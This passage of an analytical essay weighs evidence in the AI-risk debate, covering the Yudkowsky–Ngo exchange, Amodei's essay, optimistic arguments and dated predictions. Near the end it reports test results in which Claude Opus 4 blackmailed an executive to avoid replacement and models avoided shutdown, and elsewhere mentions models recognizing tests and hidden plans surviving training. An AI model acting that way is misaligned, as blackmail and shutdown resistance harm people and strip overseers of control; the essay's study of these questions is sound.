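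### Confidence and the burden of proof

The best reason to ask more of the pessimists is their confidence. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an existing unfriendly superintelligence. They ask only that the theory behind the prediction be supported by evidence and make testable predictions about earlier systems. In an earlier online discussion, Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at under 20 percent and said several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80 percent, in both cases assuming no worldwide pause. He was asking for evidence that would justify the difference.

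The strength of evidence needed rises steeply with the level of confidence. Suppose someone starts by thinking a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance. To reach 50 percent, they need evidence that is 9 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To reach 95 percent, the evidence has to be 171 times as likely, and to reach 99 percent, 891 times.

Loose concepts also limit how far an argument can take anyone. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that "goal" shifts its meaning somewhere in the argument, or doesn't apply to trained networks in the way the argument requires. If so, the argument gives no support, and the probability stays at 10 percent. Even if the argument would otherwise be a complete proof, the overall probability is

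0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

To be 99 percent confident of catastrophe from this argument, a person would have to be about 99 percent sure that the concept holds up. Someone who doubts the concept can therefore still be quite alarmed, but not nearly certain, unless other arguments that don't rely on it justify the remaining confidence.

Appeals to the burden of proof can also hide how unlikely someone thought a claim was before hearing the argument. In one discussion of these arguments, a participant pointed out that a person who thought a claim 1 percent likely before hearing the case for it, and about 1 percent likely afterward, should say "my prior is low". If they say only that the evidence is unconvincing, their low starting estimate looks like a result of the discussion, even though nobody has defended it.

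### Why vagueness is no evidence of safety

Pessimists have a strong reply to anyone who concludes that AI is safe because the argument for danger is vague. If nobody can tell how dangerous AI is, confidence that it is safe has no better basis than confidence that it is deadly. Cowen wrote that AI's effects were radically uncertain and seemed to treat this as a reason to worry less about any particular danger, which Alexander called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". One of Cowen's readers observed that real uncertainty should make pessimists more optimistic and optimists more pessimistic.

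The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that concrete evidence of such a risk might come too late. But they add that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about an alien invasion. A reader replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor also can't be confident that policies restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader is right, but the comparison with aliens still has some force, because a government can't act on every danger that nobody has ruled out. It needs some positive reason to choose this one. Pessimists can offer several, including misbehavior in current systems.

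*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets the threshold for concern at a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. It concludes that AI warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open what form the precautions should take. That omission matters because different precautions require different levels of confidence. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, a measure is worth taking when

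probability of catastrophe > cost of the measure ÷ (1,000 × share of the risk it removes).

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A research program that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. A worldwide halt that costs 200 units and removes four-fifths of the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25 percent. Someone who thinks the concepts are too loose to support a probability above 10 percent should still fund the research.

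These numbers are invented, and pessimists would say that extinction is far more than five times as bad as a halt. But if the loss is large enough, the formula justifies drastic action against any danger that anyone can imagine, including dangers that the action itself might create. Philosophers discuss a version of this problem as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet in exchange for an astronomically large but very unlikely reward. A 1 percent risk isn't in that category, since people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

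The two sides in the 2026 exchange were closer on policy than their language suggests. The skeptical author supports general preparation for emergencies, which in Finland already covers digital threats, and objects to drastic measures aimed specifically at AI. The other participant argued that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and that nobody gets "style points" for evidence if the outcome is bad. The author replied that money not spent on AI could go to a cause with proven benefits.

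Even then, as the other participant noted, a cause with better evidence doesn't necessarily do more good. The usual correction is to pull an uncertain estimate toward what such programs typically achieve. Suppose typical programs do about 5 units of good, with a standard deviation of 10, and both the benefits and the errors follow bell curves. A health program with an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 2 is then adjusted to about 9.8. An AI program with an estimate of 100 is adjusted to 24 if its standard error is 20, but to only about 6 if its standard error is 100. The AI program can rank above or below the health program depending on how uncertain its estimate is, so calling its evidence unscientific doesn't settle the comparison.

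### Predicting the end without the path

Pessimists are sometimes asked for predictions about the years before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. His supporters have good examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Similarly, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat an amateur without knowing how it will win.

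Critics also have good examples. A theory can't be expected to predict everything that leads up to an outcome, but it usually predicts some of it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, though perhaps not what color it is. People who forecast in early 2020 how many would catch COVID-19 within five months could also say roughly how many would have it after two.

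The atom and chess predictions relied on earlier evidence, since physicists had measured the half-life of many identical atoms and Stockfish had won many games. Barnett objected that the chess comparison assumes that AI will be a single player, that it will want to win, and that humans can gain only if it loses. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about those assumptions. A prediction about an endpoint deserves confidence without successful intermediate predictions when it rests on a tested law or record, but the prediction of AI catastrophe doesn't rest on one.

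One pessimist has argued that the demand is unfair for another reason. If two theories agree about everything until the end, neither is more falsifiable than the other, and an optimist who also expects powerful, goal-directed AI has no more predictions to show than a pessimist. Another participant objected that falsifiability isn't normally symmetrical. No wait, however long, can refute "Jesus will return", but his return tomorrow would refute "Jesus will never return". The objection seems correct about the definition of falsifiability, but the pessimist's point seems to be a better rule for changing one's mind, because evidence favors a theory only if some rival made that evidence less likely. A critic who demands predictions should therefore say which rival theory those predictions are supposed to beat.

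### The 2021 exchange on advance predictions

In their conversation, Ngo directly asked Yudkowsky for a correct prediction that people had derived from expected utility theory and recorded before the outcome was known. The discussion lasted under an hour, and neither man won every point.

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo program, saying that evolution trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions made with the theory rather than general evidence for it. Ngo had the stronger argument here. The Moon landings show that human abilities carry over to very unfamiliar tasks, but nobody used expected utility to forecast them, and other accounts of intelligence can explain them equally well.

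Yudkowsky made a stronger case with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He imagined a skeptic who says that the prediction doesn't count because everybody already knew about orgasms. He replied that organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, and that the theory explains why they don't. This reply is sound, because a fact that people already knew can still support a theory, provided that the theory implies it and its rivals don't. Ngo agreed that fitting past data counts. But he pointed out that the theory of evolution has also produced many new predictions, and that people have misapplied it so often that, without new predictions, it is hard to tell good uses from bad ones.

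When Ngo asked again, Yudkowsky predicted that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and prefer actions that will probably get them things they want a lot. He also predicted that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. He insisted that his fears about AI depend on nothing more exotic than this. Ngo answered that any theory can produce predictions like these.

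That was too quick, since a theory that predicted people never adapt to regulations would fail. But common sense makes the same predictions, so they can't show that expected utility theory adds anything. Where the theory goes beyond common sense, its predictions about people have sometimes failed. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences. Yudkowsky could say that humans only approximate the theory, but that is a weaker claim than the one he wanted to support.

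He did make one real advance prediction. He said that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to attach weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and will by default roughly multiply the two weights to decide how to divide limited resources between competing plans. To his credit, this was specific enough to be wrong. But nobody could check it in 2021, and Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. Ngo thought it would be very strange if a theory that made such strong claims about things nobody could yet verify did not help people understand things they could verify.

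Ngo held as a general principle that deep theories shed light in unexpected places. Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories, and Ngo said that all three had led to successful new predictions. His example for probability was the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. It implies that 100 tosses of a fair coin will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which he considered too easy.

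Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, because Ngo's example weakened Ngo's own position. Probability is a framework, and people don't judge it the way they judge a theory such as Newton's, which led astronomers to Neptune. In a later comment, Yudkowsky said that the proper question was how anyone knows that something in the world is close to the abstraction. Ngo largely accepted this, but said that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside the artificial cases where it is well defined. He noted that money "flows" and economies can be "turbulent", but nobody should use fluid dynamics to forecast a recession. He wanted advance predictions because they help to distinguish a usable concept from an evocative metaphor.

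Yudkowsky's better question is also harder for him to answer, because success in designing algorithms doesn't show that a trained network is close to an expected utility maximizer. He still needs evidence about trained networks.

Ngo's strongest argument was about hindsight. He said that people who find a theory that fits their data beautifully tend to overestimate how much the data favor it, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky had said that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, and Ngo thought this made it worse that the theory had predicted nothing new about either. Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have such predictions, but suggested that wanting them did not make them available.

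Yudkowsky then compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who tries to work out which way is north instead of announcing the need for a forest theory. He added that it would be a mistake to walk on as confidently as someone with a map. This is a good defense of acting on a rough theory, and it concedes that confidence should depend on the evidence. Ngo had never recommended standing still. He said that he was pointing to a warning sign, and that Yudkowsky was denying that any such signs existed.

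### A test on bacteria

A commenter on the published transcript proposed a prediction, as Ngo had asked, without knowing whether it was true. Bacteria need several resources, including energy, amino acids and the fats in their membranes, and they can often convert one substance into another and back again. The commenter predicted that a bacterium won't spend energy on both conversions at the same time, but will suppress one of them, depending on which substance is more plentiful.

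Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. At any moment, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance, including the energy carriers, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products. Suppose a cell ran both conversions at once, and each used up energy worth e. The values would have to satisfy

value of B ≥ value of A + e, and value of A ≥ value of B + e.

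Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2e, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. The loop would be a money pump that drains energy instead of money.

The "expected" part of the theory applies to stored resources such as fat. The value of a reserve should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might soon face, with the same weights for every kind of reserve.

The commenter allowed for exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to changes, especially in signaling networks. If biologists found an apparently wasteful loop, the commenter would expect them to discover some use for it. Another reader objected that this seemed to protect the theory from failure. The commenter answered that if biologists looked for a use and found none, that would be strong evidence against expected utility. Ngo welcomed the example and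 thought that collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to bridge the gap between his views and Yudkowsky's.

It deserves the praise because someone could run the test. Biochemists already know of such loops, called futile cycles, and have found that some generate heat or help a cell respond faster. But a determined defender could nearly always suggest some use, so a fair test would have to specify beforehand which uses count and how long to look for them.

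If the prediction succeeded, we would also learn less about AI than we might expect. Natural selection against waste already implies much of the prediction, and the commenter agreed that it looks quite trivial to anyone who understands the theory. The commenter also pointed out that a system can have consistent utilities without being a consequentialist. For example, a bacterium that never wasted a molecule would satisfy the equations without having any plans for the world outside it.

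## Whether optimistic arguments use concepts that are just as informal

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He takes the dangers seriously but accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks this argument rests on many hidden assumptions, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. His own account relies on the word "persona", which isn't obviously clearer than "goal". Other hopeful arguments about AI depend on similarly loose words.

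### Amodei's charge and the replies

In the pessimists' case as Amodei describes it, a model trained on many kinds of task, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs, learns that power helps with most goals. It would then either develop a tendency to seek power or learn to reason its way toward seeking power on each new task. It would treat the real world as one more task and seek power there too.

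Amodei objects that this assumes a model with a single narrow goal, which it pursues in a cleanly consequentialist way. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than this. On Amodei's account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives, or personas, from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods purely from the goal.

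Yudkowsky answered that a paperclip maximizer was never supposed to care only about paperclips. Pessimists talk about an AI that wants one thing because it is simpler to explain, and he says that one that wanted a hundred things would produce exactly the same results. A small example supports him. Suppose an AI has 1,000 tons of steel and values x tons of paperclips and y tons of staples at 2x + 3y. It will make 1,000 tons of staples. If it values them at 2 ln x + 3 ln y, so that each extra ton matters less than the last, it will make 400 tons of paperclips and 600 tons of staples. Either way it leaves no steel for anyone else, and the same would be true if it valued another 98 products.

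It would help if the list included people keeping control of their steel and the AI cared about this enough. The example also assumes that the AI does whatever maximizes its total score. Amodei questioned that assumption too, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address it.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an AI needn't be a consequentialist to seek power, because one that followed rules or cultivated virtues would also conclude that more power is useful. He agrees that today's models are psychologically complex, but he thinks this is how they cope with their limitations, and he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act more or less optimally. He says the same happens to humans who become advanced enough in some field. But a chess grandmaster who rarely makes a mistake on the board can still be generous or lazy away from it, because becoming very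 good at chess needn't change what a person cares about. His argument also relies on the phrase "sufficiently advanced", which is no more exact than "persona".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay's main message but put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent. He objected that Amodei seems to dismiss such estimates as "doomerism" because some people who make them are sensationalist. Greenblatt expects AI that automates AI research to lead quickly to systems far more capable than any human. These systems would probably be much more effective consequentialists than current models, so evidence about current models may not apply well to them. Amodei also expects very rapid progress, which makes it harder for him to rely on that evidence.

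Amodei's own argument for worrying is more moderate. He says that training produces some strange behaviors that will be persistent and focused, and some that will be destructive. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability plausible and "a recipe for existential danger". Those four terms are no better defined than the pessimists' terms, but his conclusion is weaker. He says that misalignment is a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. Because he claims only that the danger is plausible, his argument depends less on exactly what the terms mean.

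### Four hopeful arguments

Anyone who rejects the pessimists' case because "goal" is vague, but accepts equally vague terms in an optimistic argument, is demanding rigor from only one side. The table applies the same procedure to four optimistic arguments.

| Argument | Key concept | Can anyone measure it? | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have humanlike characters | Persona | Partly, by comparing behavior across situations | Yes, and the character has to last in new situations |
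| Models understand instructions, so they follow them | Understanding | Yes, for this purpose | Very little, since what matters is whether they comply |
| AI is easy to control because its training is controllable | Control | Yes, for particular behaviors | Yes, and control has to work on far more capable AI |
| AI is a normal technology | Normal | No, but people can measure how fast AI spreads | Very little, since it depends on separate claims about bottlenecks and control |

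#### Humanlike characters

A persona could be a manner that a model keeps up during a conversation, or it could be a lasting set of motives. Researchers can measure the first by putting a model in many situations and checking whether it stays in character. They can also examine the model's internals. Amodei reports that Anthropic has identified tens of millions of features, or internal patterns that correspond to ideas people recognize, in its Claude models, and that activating some of them changes what a model does.

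The hopeful argument needs the second meaning. It would be equivocation to argue that a model won't seize power because it writes like a kind person and kind people don't seize power. Amodei avoids this mistake. He notes that models show different personalities in different circumstances, and that a model could pick up a power-hungry persona from fiction. He also notes that some humans do terrible harm even though nearly everyone is taught not to hurt people, so a humanlike character isn't necessarily a safe one.

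One defender of Amodei's view imagined a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing its software. The agent doesn't act on this, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. A critic replied that consequentialism is so powerful that even if someone built a capable AI without it, someone else could easily build a stronger one with it. Both could be right, since the defender was describing what training produces and the critic was predicting which systems would win a competition.

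Amodei also set a target for 2026 of training Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training. People can check how often Claude does so, but someone has to judge what the "spirit" of the document requires. A model that followed it in 99.9999 percent of a billion conversations would still go against it in 1,000. That would be an excellent record if the worst result were a rude answer, but perhaps not if a single failure could do irreversible damage.

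#### Understanding instructions

Amodei rejects the view that AI can't become dangerous because developers will train it to do what people ask. Its supporters argue that nobody expects a Roomba to start murdering people, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. He answers that AI systems have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests.

A better version of the argument starts from how well language models understand requests. Researchers can measure this by asking a model which ways of carrying out an order its user would dislike, and then asking the user. But McDermott's point about replacing the name UNDERSTAND with G0034 applies here too. "The model has a great deal of G0034, so it will follow instructions" is obviously missing a step. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* identifies that step, noting that an AI can learn human values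 without adopting them.

Understanding still helps because, as Carlsmith argued, training can target a concept the model already has. But the case for expecting obedience rests on how often models have obeyed and on any reason to think they will keep obeying in new situations.

#### Control through training

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that AI has only about a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, sets out and criticizes their reasoning in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose observe that parents and teachers turn most children into reasonably decent adults with crude tools such as role models, rewards and punishments. They argue that AI developers have far better tools, because they can see and change everything in a network and can reset it to repeat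 an experiment exactly.

Byrnes thinks the comparison gives parents too much credit, a bit like praising them for raising adults with four-chambered hearts. In his view, children become kind mainly because evolution gave them innate drives, which nobody yet knows how to write down.

Pope and Belrose call networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". Byrnes would like everyone to stop using both terms, which he says confuse two separate facts. Developers can inspect and adjust any of a model's billions of numbers, which nobody can do with a brain. But finding a satisfying explanation for why a model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, whereas engineers could soon explain why an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* similarly distinguishes having a network's numbers from understanding them. Pope replied that this completely misunderstood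 what he and Belrose meant by "white box", which is at least some evidence that the term isn't clear.

"Control" is ambiguous too. Pope and Belrose count jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a developer's restrictions, as a method of controlling AI. That sense of control includes control by the wrong people. For AI to be safe, the right people have to be in control and stay in control as it becomes more capable. In the discussion *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, one participant accepted that a weaker kind of control could get a lot of useful work out of AI, but wanted an argument that people could build up from there to stronger systems, not just a feeling that gradual improvement should work.

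The essay's most specific claim is that if an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent will "notice" and make this less likely. Turner might well object to that verb. What gradient descent does is change each parameter w by

−η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error on the training examples and η is a small step size. If the plan never affects the model's answers during training, then changing a parameter used only for the plan leaves L the same. The derivative is 0, and gradient descent leaves the parameter alone.

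Pope and Belrose reply that the circuitry behind the plan could be doing something useful instead, so training will tend to rebuild it for that purpose. Many developers also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which gradually erases any that do nothing. Pope and Belrose's claim may therefore hold for some networks but not others. Researchers can investigate by planting a hidden behavior in a model and seeing whether further training removes it.

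Byrnes grants that many of the essay's claims are plausible if future AI learns the way language models do, though he finds some pessimistic stories about such AI plausible too. He expects a different kind of AI, which would keep learning while in use, as a brain does. Developers couldn't easily repeat an experiment on it, because each experiment would change it. He also expects some people to build AI that strongly wants something, even if a safe method is available. Supporting the 1 percent figure therefore requires much more than evidence that training works well on current models.

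#### Normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" broadly enough to cover even electricity and the internet. The phrase "normal technology" is meant to describe current AI, predict future AI and advise people on how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize other people's vocabulary, calling superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that "slippery concepts" such as intelligence have clouded the debate. They prefer to talk about capability and power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment.

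*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, answers the charge of incoherence with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which purports to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. In the parody, "larger" is hopelessly undefined, because a snake can be forty feet long and six inches wide, and nobody knows how to weigh a hot-air balloon fairly. This is a good answer, because a jumbo jet is still larger than a person by length, weight and volume, and so on every reasonable definition. But it doesn't show that AI will surpass humans just as clearly in everything that matters for power.

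"Normal" is also vague. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", and suggest that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Soares similarly said that his link between wanting and long tasks felt almost tautological to him. One reader, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, worried about having misunderstood the view.

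A claim that weak can't rule out an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on bolder claims, including that obstacles outside AI will limit even an AI that improves itself, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Some of their predictions are easy to test. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

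People can also measure how fast AI spreads, but the two sides choose different measures. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

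Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), as four theses that don't use the word "normal". They hold that AI is a transformative technology, but that the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also hold that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society should make resilience central to its defenses, with alignment only one part.

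This version is clearer because its key word is now "bottleneck", and people can study bottlenecks one at a time. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so the three ask how to make trials faster. They also plan to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents. In a footnote to the earlier guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

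### What tests can reach

The optimists' best reply is that their concepts, however loose, apply to systems that people can test now. Researchers can find out this year whether models stay in character and whether retraining removes a behavior. Many optimists also claim less than the pessimists do. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, describe what they see as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Pope and Belrose can't say they claim less, because they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, which is a very confident estimate.

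Pessimists answer that none of these tests involves a system able to take over. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* grants that developers can form a theory of how an AI will behave when it first sees a real way to overpower humanity, and can check the theory in simulations. But it argues that first theories often fail and that people would get only one try. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent, expresses a similar worry in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

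Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests it is given. If its failure rate were 0.03 percent, it would have had about a 95 percent chance of failing at least once, so its true rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only to situations like those in the tests, none of which offered a real opportunity to take over the world. Amodei adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and that a test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

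The AI Futures Project compares the problem to computer security. A good password will stop an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service, so spy agencies also worry about their own employees' loyalty.

The pessimists' evidence has the same limit, because no test has shown an AI seizing power when it actually could. If current models are too different from future ones for their good behavior to be reassuring, their bad behavior is weaker evidence too. Bad behavior is still somewhat stronger evidence than good behavior, because a single failure proves that training can go wrong and no number of successes can rule that out. Developers will build many systems of intermediate ability before anything capable of a takeover, and tests on those intermediate systems will be more informative than tests on today's models.

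### When both sides are informal

Pessimists can fairly reply that many of their critics also rely on informal concepts. But as with Alexander's Science Czar, a critic's inconsistency doesn't make the original claim any stronger. The reply also doesn't apply to people who have no theory of personas or control and simply think the case for near-certain catastrophe is too weak.

It does make confident optimism harder to defend. Suppose that AI poses no risk if the control developers have today will also work on far more capable systems, and a 50 percent risk if it won't. Someone who is 80 percent sure that it will should put the overall risk at

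0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10 percent. To reach 1 percent, they would have to be 98 percent sure. Doubts about "control" therefore limit how confident an optimist can be, just as doubts about "goal" limit a pessimist.

Both sides also need a premise about how agents behave in situations unlike training. Pessimists expect persistence to carry over better than obedience, while optimists expect obedience to carry over at least as well. Researchers can test these premises by giving agents increasingly unfamiliar tasks, ordering them to stop partway through, and seeing whether they lose their persistence or their obedience first.

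## What the informal concepts predicted and what happened

Developers have given AI agents long tasks, ordered some to stop, and left others able to reach things they had no permission to use. Pessimists made several predictions about goals before such agents existed, and we can now compare some of those predictions with results from 2025 and 2026.

### Scoring a prediction

A prediction counts here only if someone wrote it down and dated it before anyone knew the outcome, and only if it follows from the claim about goals. Pessimists have often predicted when powerful AI would arrive or which methods would produce it, but whether those forecasts come true is not evidence about goals.

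We also have to ask how strongly a rival explanation predicted the same thing. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance the theory gave the outcome ÷ chance the rival gave it).

Suppose someone thinks a theory and its rival are equally likely. An outcome has a 90 percent chance under the theory and a 60 percent chance under the rival. If the outcome happens, the odds in favor of the theory rise by a factor of 1.5, so confidence in it rises from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If the outcome had a 10 percent chance under the rival, confidence would rise to 90 percent.

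Failures can matter more than successes. The first outcome had a 10 percent chance of not happening under the theory and a 40 percent chance under the rival, so if it had not happened, confidence in the theory would have fallen from 50 percent to 20 percent. Three independent successes like the first would raise confidence to about 77 percent, but three tests that put similar models in similar situations are not independent, so successes in them would raise it less.

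### Five dated claims

The oldest claim comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. His 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* described tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, including protecting itself, preserving its goals and acquiring resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being switched off and break into other machines.

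The other claims come from Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo and from Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*.

| Claim | Does it follow from the concept of a goal? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008: advanced AI will protect itself and seek resources unless designers prevent it | Yes, for most goals, on his account | Capable agents that show neither tendency without any training against it |
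| Yudkowsky, 2021: making language models bigger will probably not be enough for general AI | Partly | General AI that comes from predicting text alone |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: a system without agency might prove theorems beyond human reach | Yes, as an exception he allowed | Strong theorem provers that always turn out to have other aims |
| Soares, 2023: AI that does long tasks well will want things | Almost by definition | Agents that finish long tasks but give up at obstacles |
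| Soares, 2023: people who try to shut down such an AI will be another obstacle to it | Only with a further premise about orders | Agents that get better at long tasks while respecting limits more |

Omohundro's claim is hard to refute because he allows that designers can counteract the tendencies he describes. If an AI accepts shutdown, he can say that its developers trained it to. That reply is reasonable, since a tendency can be real and still be counteracted, but it makes well-behaved products weak evidence against him. The best test would be a capable agent that nobody had trained to accept limits, and companies rarely release one.

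### Scaling and generality

In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to language models would not by itself produce truly general AI, because he thought that training a model such as GPT-3 on text did not push it through deep enough patterns of problem-solving. Developers later added other things, including reinforcement learning on difficult problems and software that runs a model in a loop. The prediction has therefore held up in the narrow sense that the leading systems did not come from scaling alone.

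It supports the concept only a little. Yudkowsky called it a suspicion and didn't say how large the missing ingredient was. Someone with no theory of goals could also have noticed that continuing a text is different from solving a new problem.

Yudkowsky had a clearer success in his older argument with Hanson about whether AI would need separate training for each domain, since GPT-3 was closer to his expectations than to Hanson's. Because Hanson had predicted otherwise, this resembles the case in which the rival gives the outcome a low probability. But they disagreed about how far abilities carry over from one domain to another, and a system can have very general abilities without having a lasting aim.

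Critics also blame Yudkowsky for failing to expect neural networks to get this far. In one online debate about his record, a participant who had reread his old posts concluded that he had consistently denied that neural networks would lead to superintelligence. Another said that MIRI had in effect bet against neural networks by hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy. A defender answered that MIRI had been asking what people should want from an AI, however it was built. The critics seem to be right that Yudkowsky missed something important, but his mistake was about how AI would be built. His definition of optimization as hitting a small target implies nothing about whether a neural network or some other kind of program will hit it.

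By the same reasoning, if his mistaken expectations about neural networks don't count against the concept, pessimists can't now cite the success of neural networks as evidence for it.

### Mathematics

Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without goals about the outside world, and Yudkowsky accepted that a system without agency might do this. Yudkowsky thought that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects such as mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

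AI systems passed that level in mathematics in 2026. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step.

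The model had also solved two open problems about black holes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of them. Physicists had shown in 1983 that black holes form abruptly as certain simplified universes heat up, if the universes are large. A calculation for very small universes, begun in 2003, had been too laborious to finish. The model completed it largely on its own.

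Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing a narrow prover with little agency, while these results came from agents or from general-purpose models that also write software. The results therefore can't show that mathematics is possible without agency. They don't show that it requires agency either, since developers had commercial reasons to build agents anyway.

The published accounts describe systems working on the problems people gave them, which is some evidence about whether extraordinary ability brings aims that nobody assigned. Suppose this outcome had a 90 percent chance if Ngo's view was right and a 60 percent chance if a pessimistic view was right. Someone who began at even odds should then lower the probability of the pessimistic view from 50 percent to 40 percent. That meaningfully counts against the claim that any sufficiently deep thinking comes with an ambition to change the world, although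 Yudkowsky had expressed a worry rather than a firm forecast.

A pessimist can fairly answer that mathematics is an unusually safe subject, because a valid proof doesn't require money, permission, or getting anyone out of the way. Evidence about whether AI systems seek power or resist shutdown has to come from tasks in which people can be obstacles.

### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In the best-known tests, Anthropic's researchers gave each model control of an email account at an invented company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models usually avoided being switched off.

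Both results are what Omohundro's claim would lead us to expect. They are also what several other explanations would lead us to expect.

One explanation is that the model was imitating text. The emails contain a secret, a threat and a deadline, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can predict how such a story continues. This explains why the model chose blackmail in particular, which a drive for self-protection does not. It explains the shutdown results less well, because a series of math problems bears little resemblance to a story.

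Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This is fairly good evidence against another explanation for the blackmail, that the model recognized a test and was simply role-playing. If it had been, it should have used blackmail more often when it thought the situation was artificial. However, a model's behavior may not depend on what it writes about its situation.

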